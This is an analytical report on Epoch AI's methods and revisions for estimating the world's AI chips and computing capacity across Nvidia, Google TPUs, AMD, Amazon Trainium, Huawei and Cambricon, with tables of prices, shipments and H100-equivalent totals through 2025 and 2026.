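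### The code error of January 2026

Three weeks after launch, Epoch AI found that its Nvidia code had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, so it counted too few chips. Correcting the error raised the estimate of H100s and H200s above the number Nvidia had apparently disclosed. Epoch then raised its price assumptions slightly, and its cumulative estimate for the two chips ended up almost unchanged.

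Adjusting an uncertain price to match a company's own count is reasonable, and Epoch disclosed the adjustment. But the adjustment makes Blackwell the better test of the method, because Epoch left the model's 15% error there uncorrected.

Huang's figure of 3 million is the best count of Blackwell chips through October 2025. The model is still needed to split that total between B200s and B300s, assign chips to quarters and estimate what Nvidia sold afterward.

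### Nvidia's sales in late 2026

Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in the following year. It was $57.0 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, then $68.1 billion, $81.6 billion and $96.2 billion in the next three quarters. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers.

That quarter brought the first revenue from Rubin chips. Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had recognized no Rubin sales through July 2026, although it had started shipping the chips by the time Epoch wrote. In August, Nvidia forecast $20 billion of sales for the next quarter, about 20% of data center revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported sales of $20 billion, as forecast, which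 is 19% of data center revenue.

Blackwell still made up most of Nvidia's chip sales in late 2026. If compute was 80% to 84% of data center revenue, compute revenue was about $86 billion to $90 billion. Subtracting $20 billion for Rubin leaves $66 billion to $70 billion, most of it presumably from Blackwell. The remainder is a rough figure because the $20 billion is for whole Rubin systems and may include networking equipment.

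Rubin's share is likely to rise quickly. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reported that Rubin's launch was the fastest in Nvidia's history and that hyperscalers put the systems into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell (the GB200 and GB300 line).

Converting the $20 billion into a number of chips requires a price per Rubin chip, but Epoch's published price assumptions stop at the B300. With Rubin, the choice of number format also starts to matter. If a Rubin chip cost twice as much as a B300, and Rubin made up a fifth of Nvidia's chip revenue and B300s the rest, Rubin would account for about 30% of the computing capacity sold when measured at 8 bits, but only 17% at 16 bits. Huang also counted each Rubin chip as two GPUs on his slide, so any future total for Rubin needs the same check as the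 figure of 6 million Blackwells.

In October 2025, almost all the compute revenue left after subtracting Hopper sales came from Blackwell. By August 2026, Nvidia was also producing a separate inference chip, the Groq 3 LPX, and had announced that SpaceXAI would deploy Nvidia's Vera CPUs, which are not AI chips. If Nvidia reports these sales as compute revenue, assigning the whole remainder to Blackwell will overcount GPUs.

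secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects $130 billion of revenue in the quarter to January 2027, which has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. That is 12% more than in the previous quarter, but only about 4% more per week. An estimate that spreads the quarter's chips over 13 weeks would therefore overstate the growth in Nvidia's shipments.

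## Estimating Google's and AMD's chips from revenue and cost

Google had no TPU sales to report until 2026, so Epoch AI starts from Google's payments to Broadcom. Google designs the architecture of each TPU. Broadcom works out the physical design, orders the manufacturing from TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Neither company publishes the payments or the price of a TPU, so Epoch estimates both.

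### What Google pays Broadcom

Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue every quarter. The figure includes networking products as well as custom AI chips for several customers, and Broadcom's executives have said that custom chips make up roughly 65% to 70% of it. Epoch AI uses that share to work down to Google's spending:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's AI chip revenue | $12.2 billion | about $20 billion |
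| Custom chips only | $8–8.5 billion | about $13 billion |
| Customers other than Google | about $1 billion | about 10% of custom chips |
| Google's spending on TPUs | $7–7.5 billion | about $12 billion |

Broadcom's fiscal years end around the start of November.

The $1 billion in the 2024 column is Meta's reported $987 million of spending with Broadcom. Some of that may have gone to networking products, in which case Epoch subtracted too much. But Epoch may also have left out a customer. Counterpoint Research reported in 2025 that Broadcom's three established custom-chip customers were believed to be Google, Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's owner. If ByteDance spent $500 million on custom chips in 2024, Google's spending would have been about 7% lower than Epoch's estimate.

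Epoch AI compared three rougher methods of estimating Google's spending on TPUs in 2025. If TPU spending grew about 75%, as Google's total capital spending did, it reached $12 billion to $13 billion. If Google accounted for 90% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue, it spent about $12 billion. Other analysts' models gave $11 billion to $13 billion. The first method is the weakest, because capital spending also includes buildings and other equipment, and because $13 billion would leave no custom-chip revenue from Broadcom's other customers.

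### Building up the price of a TPU

For the price, Epoch first estimates what a TPU costs Broadcom to produce, using a bill of materials, a list of the parts and their costs:

- **Processor.** A factory makes many processors on one silicon wafer, so each costs the price of the wafer divided by the number that work. Epoch combines reported wafer prices with analysts' estimates of the processor's size and assumptions about how many are defective.
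- **Memory.** AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory packaged beside the processor. Its cost is the chip's memory capacity multiplied by a reported price per gigabyte.
- **Packaging.** TSMC joins the processor and memory in one package. Epoch estimates the cost from TSMC's packaging revenue and capacity.
- **Other parts.** These include the circuit board, power delivery, assembly and testing.

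The parts for the TPU v7, also called Ironwood, cost between $4,600 and $5,500 in total. Epoch leaves out the networking equipment that connects TPUs because Broadcom doesn't count it as custom-chip revenue.

The next step is to add Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price that remains after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The calculation for the TPU v7, using Epoch's range of margins, looks like this:

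| Broadcom's margin | Price if the chip costs $4,600 | Price if it costs $5,050 | Price if it costs $5,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $9,200 | $10,100 | $11,000 |
| 57.5% | $10,800 | $11,900 | $12,900 |
| 65% | $13,100 | $14,400 | $15,700 |

Epoch's own simulation gives a median price of about $12,000 and a range of $9,800 to $14,700. The margin affects the price more than the cost does. Going from the lowest cost to the highest raises the price by 20%, while going from the lowest margin to the highest raises it by 43%.

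The evidence on Broadcom's margin on custom chips is mixed. In early 2024, its chief executive, Hock Tan, said that these chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then around 75%. In 2025, Broadcom consistently said that their margins were lower than the company's overall margin, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026, Tan firmly rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50%, and Epoch AI took his answer to mean about 60% to 65%.

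Epoch's range for 2024 therefore excludes the 75% margin that Tan seemed to suggest that year. If Broadcom did earn that margin on TPUs, their prices were about 70% higher than Epoch's middle estimate, and Google got about 40% fewer chips for the same money.

Outside estimates of the v7's price run from $8,000 to $13,000. The lowest comes from a semiconductor research firm whose prices for three earlier TPUs closely match Epoch's. But if Epoch's production cost is right, a price of $8,000 would leave Broadcom a margin of 31% to 43%, which is lower than any of the evidence on margins suggests. The Information's report of $12,000 and another analyst's estimate of $13,000 fit that evidence much better.

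### Why the mix of TPU versions matters most

Google has bought several versions of the TPU, and the newer ones provide far more computing power per dollar. The next table combines the median prices from Epoch AI with the conversion rates in its database:

| TPU version | Median price to Google | H100e per chip | Chips for $1 billion | H100e for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | $3,400 | 0.14 | 294,000 | 41,000 |
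| v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| v5p | $6,000 | 0.46 | 167,000 | 77,000 |
| v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

A billion dollars buys a third fewer v6e chips than v5e chips, but the v6e chips provide three times as much computing power in total. An estimate that uses the correct spending and prices can therefore still be badly wrong about Google's computing power if it assumes the wrong mix of chips.

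The estimate of Google's computing power depends heavily on which chips it bought. In Broadcom's third fiscal quarter of 2025, from May to early August, AI revenue was $5.2 billion, according to Counterpoint Research. If 65% of that came from custom chips, and Google accounted for 90% of the custom-chip revenue, Google spent about $3.04 billion. That would buy 742,000 v6e chips, equivalent to 688,000 H100s, or 1.13 million v5e chips, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s.

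The first answer is much closer to Epoch AI's data, which list 691,000 TPUs for April to June and 781,000 for July to September, nearly all of them v6es. But neither company publishes the mix, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with people who know the TPU business, so outsiders can't fully check this part of the estimate.

Epoch has some rules for estimating when one chip replaces another. Nvidia sells old and new chips side by side for several quarters after introducing a new generation. Google tends to switch quickly from one TPU to the next, although it buys inference chips (such as the v5e and v6e) and training chips (the v5p and v7) in parallel. Production of a TPU starts before or around the time Google announces a preview. Broadcom was making meaningful numbers of v5es several months before the August 2023 preview, so an estimate based on the announcement would date that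 chip too late.

Epoch describes v5p production as roughly steady through fiscal 2025, but its data show production falling from about 134,000 chips in the last quarter of 2024 to none by the third quarter of 2025. A dollar spent on v5ps bought about a third as much computing power as one spent on v6es, so if that description is right, the 2025 total is too high.

### The January 2026 revision

Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, but raised its estimate of the number of chips by only 5.3% and of their total cost by 2.7%. Experts had told Epoch that Google moved to new TPUs faster than Epoch had assumed in the first version of its model. In the new version, the v6e first appears in the third quarter of 2024 and makes up most TPUs by the first quarter of 2025, while the v5e largely disappears by the end of 2024.

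Epoch also lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margins for the years after fiscal 2023, from 50–70% to 50–65%. The midpoint fell from 60% to 57.5%, which makes each chip about 6% cheaper, so the same spending buys about 6% more chips. That alone could explain the small rise in the chip count. The much larger rise in computing power came mainly from the new mix of chips.

Epoch AI's intervals are wide even after the revision. For July to September 2025, it estimates 563,000 to 921,000 v6es and 24,000 to 78,000 v7s. The v7's range is wider in relative terms because production was only beginning, so a small change in the assumed start date changes the count a lot.

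### TPU shipments in 2026

Somala and You (2026) estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second. Their total computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100e, because a larger share of them were powerful models. These are probably Broadcom's fiscal quarters, since Broadcom had reported results only through 2 August when Epoch published the estimate in November.

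| Period | TPUs | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.19 million | 0.73 million | 0.33 |
| 1 January to 2 November 2025 | 2.35 million | 2.17 million | 0.92 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 485,000 | about 1 million | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 800,000 | about 2 million | 2.5 |

The first two rows are totals of Epoch AI's data from January 2026, and the second-quarter figures follow from the growth rates that Somala and You give. From July to September 2025, Google received 781,000 TPUs with a combined computing power of 0.8 million H100e. A year later the number of chips was almost the same, but their combined power was 2.5 times as high.

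The average of 2.5 H100e per chip is slightly above the TPU v7's 2.33. The difference could be due to rounding or a newer chip. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of the TPU 8i, Google's next inference chip, in its third fiscal quarter.

Broadcom's growth suggests that the old revenue shares no longer hold. In March 2026 it forecast $10.7 billion of AI revenue for its second fiscal quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom AI revenue surges in fiscal first quarter* (2026). Tan reported $16.7 billion for the third. If Broadcom met its second-quarter forecast, its AI revenue grew by 56% from the second quarter to the third. The number of TPUs grew faster, even as the mix shifted toward more powerful and presumably more expensive models. TPUs must therefore have made up a growing share of Broadcom's AI revenue, unless their prices fell.

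It is getting harder to separate Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue from that of other customers. In Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Tan describes growing shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta as well as TPUs for Google and Anthropic. The bank HSBC had expected Google's share of custom-chip revenue to be 78% in 2026, compared with Epoch's figure of 90% for 2025.

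### When outside customers buy TPUs

Epoch's method works best when Google is the only buyer of TPUs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tan had named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion TPU order. LongPort's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* describes Broadcom selling about 400,000 TPU v7s directly to Anthropic for about the same amount.

The $10 billion price comes to $25,000 per chip, about twice the $12,000 Epoch thinks Google pays. It probably covers complete systems, including networking and other equipment. Dividing $10 billion by $12,000 would give 833,000 chips, more than double the reported number. An estimate for 2026 therefore has to separate direct sales from Google's own purchases and use a different price for each.

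In Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, says the company began delivering TPU systems to customers' data centers in the second quarter of 2026 and expects most of the revenue from these sales in 2027. Google buys the chips from Broadcom first, so adding a count based on Google's TPU sales to one based on Broadcom's revenue would count them twice. A count based on Google's sales would also date the chips too late, because Google is building up inventory before it delivers the systems.

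A count based on Broadcom's revenue can also miss TPUs. Google's eighth generation includes a training chip, the TPU 8t, as well as the 8i. Tan told analysts that the 8t comes from MediaTek, another chip designer, so Google's payments for it won't appear in Broadcom's revenue. As 8t shipments grow, the Broadcom count will fall further below the total number of TPUs.

The database's cost column has listed the price Google pays Broadcom for TPUs, but Epoch AI plans to list the average price paid by all TPU customers once outsiders buy them. The recorded cost per TPU could then rise even if Google still pays the same price.

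### AMD's AI chips

For AMD's AI chips, sold under the name Instinct, Epoch uses the same revenue-based method as for Nvidia, but it first has to separate them from the server processors in AMD's data center revenue. Its main evidence is AMD's statement that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI spreads that total over the year, using Lisa Su's remark about the second quarter as a guide:

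| Quarter | Data center revenue | Estimated share from AI chips | AI chip revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.34 billion | 30% | $0.7 billion |
| Q2 2024 | $2.83 billion | 36% | just over $1 billion |
| Q3 2024 | $3.55 billion | 42% | $1.5 billion |
| Q4 2024 | $3.86 billion | 47% | $1.8 billion |
| Q1 2025 | $3.67 billion | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $3.24 billion | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3 billion |
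| Q3 2025 | $4.34 billion | 40–53% | $1.7–2.4 billion |

Epoch AI lists AI chips at 44% of AMD's data center revenue for 2024, but its quarterly figures add up to $5 billion out of $12.6 billion, or 40%. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch gives a share of 35% to 50% in one place and 40% to 53% in another. The chips in its data for that quarter cost about $2.06 billion at its listed prices, which puts their share near the middle of the higher range.

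AMD's sales were weak in the first half of 2025 for two reasons. In April, new US export controls restricted sales of the MI308, which AMD had designed for China, and AMD took an $800 million charge. Demand for the new MI325X was also unexpectedly low. Sales recovered in the third quarter, when AMD introduced the MI350 series.

Epoch's prices come mostly from analysts and press reports:

| AMD chip | Price range | H100e per chip | H100e for $1 billion at the middle price |
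|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | $10,000–15,000 | 1.32 | 106,000 |
| MI325X | $10,000–20,000 | 1.32 | 88,000 |
| MI350X | $22,000–25,000 | 2.33 | 99,000 |
| MI355X | $25,000–30,000 | 2.54 | 92,000 |

Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000 for each MI300X, the bottom of the range. The MI325X has the widest range because Epoch thinks weak demand may have led AMD to offer discounts to large buyers.

AMD's four chips provide similar computing power per dollar, so a mistake about AMD's mix affects the computing power estimate much less than a mistake about Google's. It can still distort the estimated number of chips. In Epoch's data, AMD's quarterly shipments fell from about 171,000 chips in the last quarter of 2024 to 114,000 in the third quarter of 2025, but their total computing power barely changed, at just over 200,000 H100e.

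The MI300A, which AMD designed more for scientific computing than for AI, is a possible exception. It provides about one H100e for only $6,000 to $7,500, a price that Epoch AI derived from the cost of the El Capitan supercomputer. El Capitan received 44,500 MI300As, mostly in the second and third quarters of 2024, and Epoch says that shipments then declined. But Epoch's data list about 110,000 for the year, with the most in the fourth quarter. Unless other buyers took the rest, some of the revenue attributed to MI300As probably came from MI300Xs, which would make Epoch's total for AMD slightly too high.

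That error would be small compared with the uncertainty about revenue. The top of Epoch's range for AMD's AI chip revenue in the second quarter of 2025 is 60% above the bottom, so at fixed prices the estimated number of chips varies by the same percentage.

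## Estimating Amazon's and China's chips from disclosures and analysts

Amazon's accounts contain no figure that could be divided by a chip price to estimate how many chips it has. So far the company has used its Trainium chips itself or rented them out through AWS, and a rented chip brings in money every quarter rather than once, as a sale would. Amazon also doesn't report Trainium's rental revenue separately. In February 2026, Amazon (2026) gave only a combined run rate (the latest revenue scaled up to a full year) of over $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton, its general-purpose server processor. By the second quarter the figure was $25 billion, but it also covered Nitro, a line of networking and security chips, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026).

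Amazon's spending is also hard to use for estimating its chip count. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. At that price, 1.1 million chips would cost $4.4 billion, about 3% of the $131.8 billion Amazon spent on property and equipment in 2025.

Epoch therefore first counted Trainium2s from sites that outsiders can observe, and a month later Amazon published its own number.

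### The first estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2s

The January 2026 estimate started from two data center campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One is in New Carlisle, Indiana, and the other is near Canton, Mississippi. The calculation was:

all Trainium2s = Trainium2s at the two campuses ÷ the campuses' share of all Trainium2s

Epoch AI estimated that New Carlisle had 1 million Trainium2 chips and Canton had about 300,000. It guessed that the two campuses held about half of all Trainium2s, which gave a total of 2 million to 3 million, with a point estimate of 2.5 million.

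The campus counts came from satellite images and Amazon's own statements. Satellite images show buildings but not the chips inside, so the counts relied heavily on the statements. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in late 2025 that the project had 500,000 Trainium2s and would have 1 million by the end of the year, according to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* (2025). Epoch AI had no confirmation that Amazon had met this target, but counted the full million because it reasoned that Amazon must have obtained the chips before installing them.

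The evidence for the campuses' share was indirect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, most of which predated the two campuses, was about 15% of its capacity at the end of the year. So some of Anthropic's chips were elsewhere, and Amazon had others for its own products. But SemiAnalysis also described Anthropic as the only large outside user of Trainium2, with needs well above Amazon's own.

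Amazon had also said that Trainium2 revenue grew 150% from the second quarter of 2025 to the third, just as the campuses came into use. That means 60% of the third quarter's revenue was new. If most of the new revenue came from the campuses, they already made up more than half of the rented chips, and New Carlisle was still growing. Amazon's internal chips don't appear in this revenue, so the campuses' share of all Trainium2s would have been somewhat lower, but the evidence still pointed to more than half.

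### Amazon's count and the correction

On 5 February 2026, Amazon announced that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI switched to Amazon's figure on 23 March, which lowered its estimate by 1.1 million chips, or about 720,000 H100 equivalents.

Epoch AI has also revised its campus counts, to about 714,000 chips at New Carlisle and 320,000 at Canton in late December 2025. Combining these with Amazon's total gives an idea of where the first estimate went wrong:

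| | January 2026 estimate | Revised campus counts and Amazon's total |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,000,000 | 714,000 |
| Canton | 300,000 | 320,000 |
| Both campuses | 1.3 million | 1.03 million |
| Campuses' share of all Trainium2s | 52% | 74% |
| All Trainium2s | 2.5 million | 1.4 million |

The share is the assumption most likely to have been wrong. Changing only the share, to 74%, lowers the estimate from 2.5 million to about 1.8 million. Changing only the campus counts lowers it to 2 million.

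This isn't certain, because the revised campus counts could also be too high. In its February release, Amazon still put Project Rainier, its name for the Anthropic campuses, at "500,000+" Trainium2s. Epoch notes that Amazon often uses the name for New Carlisle alone. If New Carlisle had only about 500,000 chips, the two campuses held about 820,000, or 59% of the total, and the campus count was the larger error. But Amazon had been giving the 500,000 figure since the autumn, so the release may have repeated an old number.

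Dividing by a guessed share also makes the total very sensitive to the guess. A campus count of 1.03 million chips implies a total of 2.1 million if the share is 50% and 1.4 million if it is 74%. Epoch's 2025 estimate of Nvidia's chips had a similar gap, but Nvidia's revenue limited how many chips could be missing. Amazon's accounts contained nothing that set a similar limit for Trainium.

Epoch has since built a more careful version of the campus model. It assumes that the campuses hold 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2s and that Anthropic uses 60% to 90% of all Trainium2s. The central estimate is 1.9 million Trainium2s in total, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's count of 1.4 million is near the bottom of that interval. Using the middle estimate of the number of chips at the campuses, the model gives 1.4 million only if both shares are near the top of their ranges.

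Morgan Stanley's forecast was more accurate. In early 2025 the bank used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year, or 1.4 million if Amazon also used the capacity reserved for Trainium3. In January Epoch wrote that this looked like an underestimate, but its current figures put 2025 deliveries at 1.1 million.

### What "landed" leaves open

A company's count is much stronger evidence than an inference from buildings, but it can be unclear what the company counted. "Landed" could mean that the chips had been delivered to Amazon or that they were already running. Epoch wants to count delivered chips, to match its data for other designers. If Amazon counted only running chips, it had received more than 1.4 million.

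On the other hand, the number probably overstates how many chips Amazon had at the end of December. It appeared outside the part of the release that covers the quarter, so it probably describes early February. Epoch estimates that Amazon received about 650,000 Trainium2s in the second half of 2025, or roughly 3,500 a day. At that pace, another 36 days would add about 127,000 chips, or 9% of the total.

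The number is also a minimum, since Jassy said on the earnings call that Amazon had landed "over 1.4 million", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. A total of 1.5 million or more seems unlikely, because Jassy would presumably have used the bigger number. Epoch keeps 1.4 million as its estimate for the end of 2025 and suggests an error of perhaps 10%.

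Amazon's count doesn't include a breakdown by quarter. For that, Epoch uses a SemiAnalysis chart of relative production, which it had to measure from the image. The chart has about four times as many Trainium2s in 2025 as in 2024, which leads to this rough timeline:

| Period | Trainium2 deliveries |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 300,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 450,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 650,000 |

The timeline conflicts with the campus data. It shows Amazon receiving 750,000 Trainium2s by the middle of 2025, but Epoch estimates that the two campuses alone held that many by then, which leaves none for Anthropic's earlier sites or for Amazon. Either Amazon had received more of the chips by mid-2025 than the timeline shows, or the campus count for that date is too high. This doesn't affect the total for the end of 2025, but it would affect a growth rate calculated from these quarters.

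### Trainium3 and the older chips

Epoch leaves out Trainium3. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) announced the chip's general availability in December 2025 but gave no volumes. The only public number Epoch found was Morgan Stanley's February 2025 forecast that TSMC would produce about 180,000 of the chips that year, which would equal about 229,000 H100s.

Few Trainium3 chips could have been in use by the end of 2025. Amazon later dated the first shipments to the start of 2026, and CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS’ $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy* quoted Jassy as saying in February that the company had "just started shipping" the chip. Omitting the chip therefore makes little difference to a total for 2025, but it would leave a serious gap in one for 2026, since Amazon expected customers to commit to nearly all its Trainium3 supply by the middle of that year.

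Estimates for chips older than Trainium2 differ by a factor of five. SemiAnalysis's chart implies that Amazon produced about 200,000 Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own chips, across all types, that year. Subtracting 300,000 Trainium2s leaves about 1 million older chips, unless Omdia assumed many more Trainium2s.

This matters much less for computing power, because each older chip is about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2. The range of 200,000 to 1 million chips equals 40,000 to 200,000 H100e. Even at the high figure, the older chips would provide less than a fifth of the computing power of all Amazon's AI chips.

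### Amazon's later disclosures

Amazon has published several more numbers since February 2026, but none is a new total for Trainium. In its first-quarter results, Amazon said it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips over the past 12 months and that more than half were Trainium, which means more than 1.05 million Trainium chips across all generations.

If those 12 months ended in March, Epoch's timeline accounts for about 890,000 of the chips between April and December 2025, which leaves at least 160,000 Trainiums for the first three months of 2026. Those would equal about 105,000 H100s if all were Trainium2s and about 205,000 if all were Trainium3s.

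In October, Jassy said that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That is 2.25 million chips a year, slightly more than the earlier rate of 2.1 million, or one every 15 seconds. The computing power added each year could still have grown a lot, since a Trainium3 counts for nearly twice as much as a Trainium2. But the October figure covers all AI chips, including Nvidia's, so estimators can't use it to work out how many were Trainiums.

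In December, Amazon said that Claude ran on more than 1 million Trainium2s, according to 金融界. That would be more than 70% of the 1.4 million Amazon had received by February, which fits a high share for Anthropic better than it fits Epoch's original guess. The comparison is inexact because Amazon may have received more Trainium2s between December and February.

A revenue-based estimate may become possible for some of Amazon's chips, because Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, report that Amazon will start selling Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027. An estimator will have to account for a sale price that is presumably well above Amazon's production cost, and separate those sales from rental revenue. Estimating the chips that stay in Amazon's data centers will still require another method.

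### Huawei

For Huawei, Epoch combines estimates from SemiAnalysis, the research firm Bernstein and the US Commerce Department, and from reports by the Chinese technology site 36kr, the Financial Times and Bloomberg.

| Source | 910B in 2024 | 910C in 2024 | 910B in 2025 | 910C in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 450,000 | 50,000 | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Bernstein | 450,000 | – | 350,000 | 350,000 |
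| 36kr | 400,000 | – | – | – |
| Financial Times | 200,000 | – | – | – |
| Bloomberg | – | – | – | 300,000 |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 for both chips | 200,000 for both chips |
| Epoch AI's choice | 400,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 | 600,000 |

Most of the sources roughly agree about 2024. For 2025, they disagree mainly about how quickly Huawei moved from the 910B to the 910C, which has more than twice the computing power. SemiAnalysis estimates 15% more chips in total than Bernstein, but because more of them are 910Cs, its total computing power is more than 40% higher, at about 556,000 H100e compared with about 392,000.

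Epoch chose about 600,000 910Cs, relying on SemiAnalysis because it specializes in semiconductors and published far more detail than the other sources. Epoch knew the competing estimates mainly from short mentions in the press. This is a reasonable way to choose, but a more detailed estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, and outsiders can't check this one as they can a calculation from Nvidia's revenue.

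If the Commerce Department counted only domestic production, as Epoch suspects, Huawei's total output could still have been around 800,000, because Huawei also relied on TSMC processors and imported memory until the United States tightened its export controls. The Commerce Department's lower number would then be more useful for estimating how many chips Huawei could make without foreign parts.

Epoch's simulation gives 530,000 H100e for 2025, about 460,000 of them from 910Cs, up from 180,000 for 2024. The 90% interval for 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000. That is narrow for such weak evidence, and narrower in relative terms than most of Epoch's intervals for companies with better data. The total implied by Bernstein's mix falls outside it. In effect, Epoch assumes that SemiAnalysis is approximately right, and anyone less sure of that would need a range that starts below 400,000.

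### Cambricon

Cambricon is much smaller than Huawei, but its annual report states how many chips it sold. The total for 2025 was 117,436. The complication is that this includes small "edge" chips for use in devices outside data centers, as well as the Siyuan 590, its main AI chip. Epoch separates them as follows:

1. Cambricon's sales volume grew 201.57% in 2025, so it sold about 38,900 chips in 2024.
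2. Production grew 409.84% to 127,673, so Cambricon made about 25,000 chips in 2024. Epoch takes this as the number of Siyuan 590s sold that year, because outside estimates were 25,000 to 26,000.
3. The other 13,900 chips sold in 2024 must have been edge chips. They brought in 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan each.
4. Edge revenue fell to 3.39 million yuan in 2025. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips.
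5. Subtracting these from 117,436 leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s, or roughly 29,000 H100e.

The second step is questionable because the production figure covers all of Cambricon's products. Treating all 25,000 chips as Siyuan 590s implies that every edge chip sold in 2024 came from older stock. However, the 2025 result hardly depends on this assumption. If Cambricon sold only 20,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024, the same method gives about 107,600 for 2025. If it sold no edge chips in 2025, the result would be 117,436, or 6.5% above Epoch's estimate.

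Cambricon's revenue provides a partial check. Dividing its 2025 revenue from data center products by 110,200 chips gives about 58,800 yuan each, compared with a reported market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. Discounts for large buyers could explain the slightly lower average. The same calculation for 2024 gives about 46,600 yuan, and Epoch suggests this is because ByteDance, then by far the largest customer, had negotiated a low price.

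Epoch divides each year's chips among the quarters in proportion to revenue, which assumes a constant price within the year. If the price increase happened during 2025, this method assigns too many chips to the later quarters and overstates Cambricon's growth.

Epoch's outlook for 2026 warrants more caution than its count for 2025. Its summary table gives a combined target of about 500,000 for the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. But the Bloomberg report behind the table gives 500,000 as the target for all chips, with these two models making up no more than 300,000.

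## Adding up the total and judging its error

The table below adds up the data that Epoch AI published in late January 2026, three weeks after the launch. Cambricon was not yet in the database, but its roughly 135,000 Siyuan 590s would have added only about 35,000 H100e.

| Designer | H100e through September 2025 | Share | H100e in all rows | Last date covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.66 million | 64.5% | 11.38 million | 26 October 2025 |
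| Google | 2.80 million | 16.9% | 3.10 million | 2 November 2025 |
| Amazon | 1.49 million | 9.0% | 1.88 million | 31 December 2025 |
| AMD | 1.02 million | 6.1% | 1.02 million | 30 September 2025 |
| Huawei | 0.58 million | 3.5% | 0.71 million | 31 December 2025 |
| Total | 16.5 million | 100% | 18.1 million | – |

The total was 16.5 million H100 equivalents on 30 September 2025, the last date for which there are data from all five designers. Adding every row gives 18.1 million, but that isn't the total for any single date, because the designers' data end at different times.

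### What date the 15 million describes

The launch figure of "more than 15 million" most likely describes the end of September 2025 too. The late January data include the 36% increase in Google's computing power, and removing it by dividing Google's 2.80 million by 1.36 lowers the September total to 15.8 million. The same adjustment lowers the total of all the rows to 17.3 million, which Epoch AI would presumably have announced as more than 17 million. This isn't proof, because Epoch AI also corrected its Nvidia prices in that revision and gave the net effect only for the H100 and H200.

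The Decoder correctly reported that global capacity "now exceeds" 15 million H100 equivalents, but it was already closer to 20 million when Epoch released the data on 8 January 2026.

### New sales and revised estimates

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from May, gives totals for three dates in 2025. The table compares them with the January data, before and after replacing the original 2.5 million Trainium2s with Amazon's 1.4 million:

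| Date | January data | With Amazon's Trainium2 count | Epoch's figure in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 12.6 million | 12.2 million | about 12 million |
| End of September 2025 | 16.5 million | 16.0 million | about 16 million |
| End of December 2025 | – | – | about 20 million |

Epoch's correction removed 1.1 million Trainium2s, or about 0.7 million H100e. It lowered the total through September by only about 0.6 million H100e, because Epoch had counted some of those chips in the last quarter of the year. The correction also moved Amazon from third place to fourth, behind AMD.

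The two large revisions nearly cancelled out. The TPU revision added about 0.7 million H100 equivalents to the September total and the Trainium2 revision removed about 0.6 million, so almost all of the increase from 15.8 million at launch to 20 million came from new sales.

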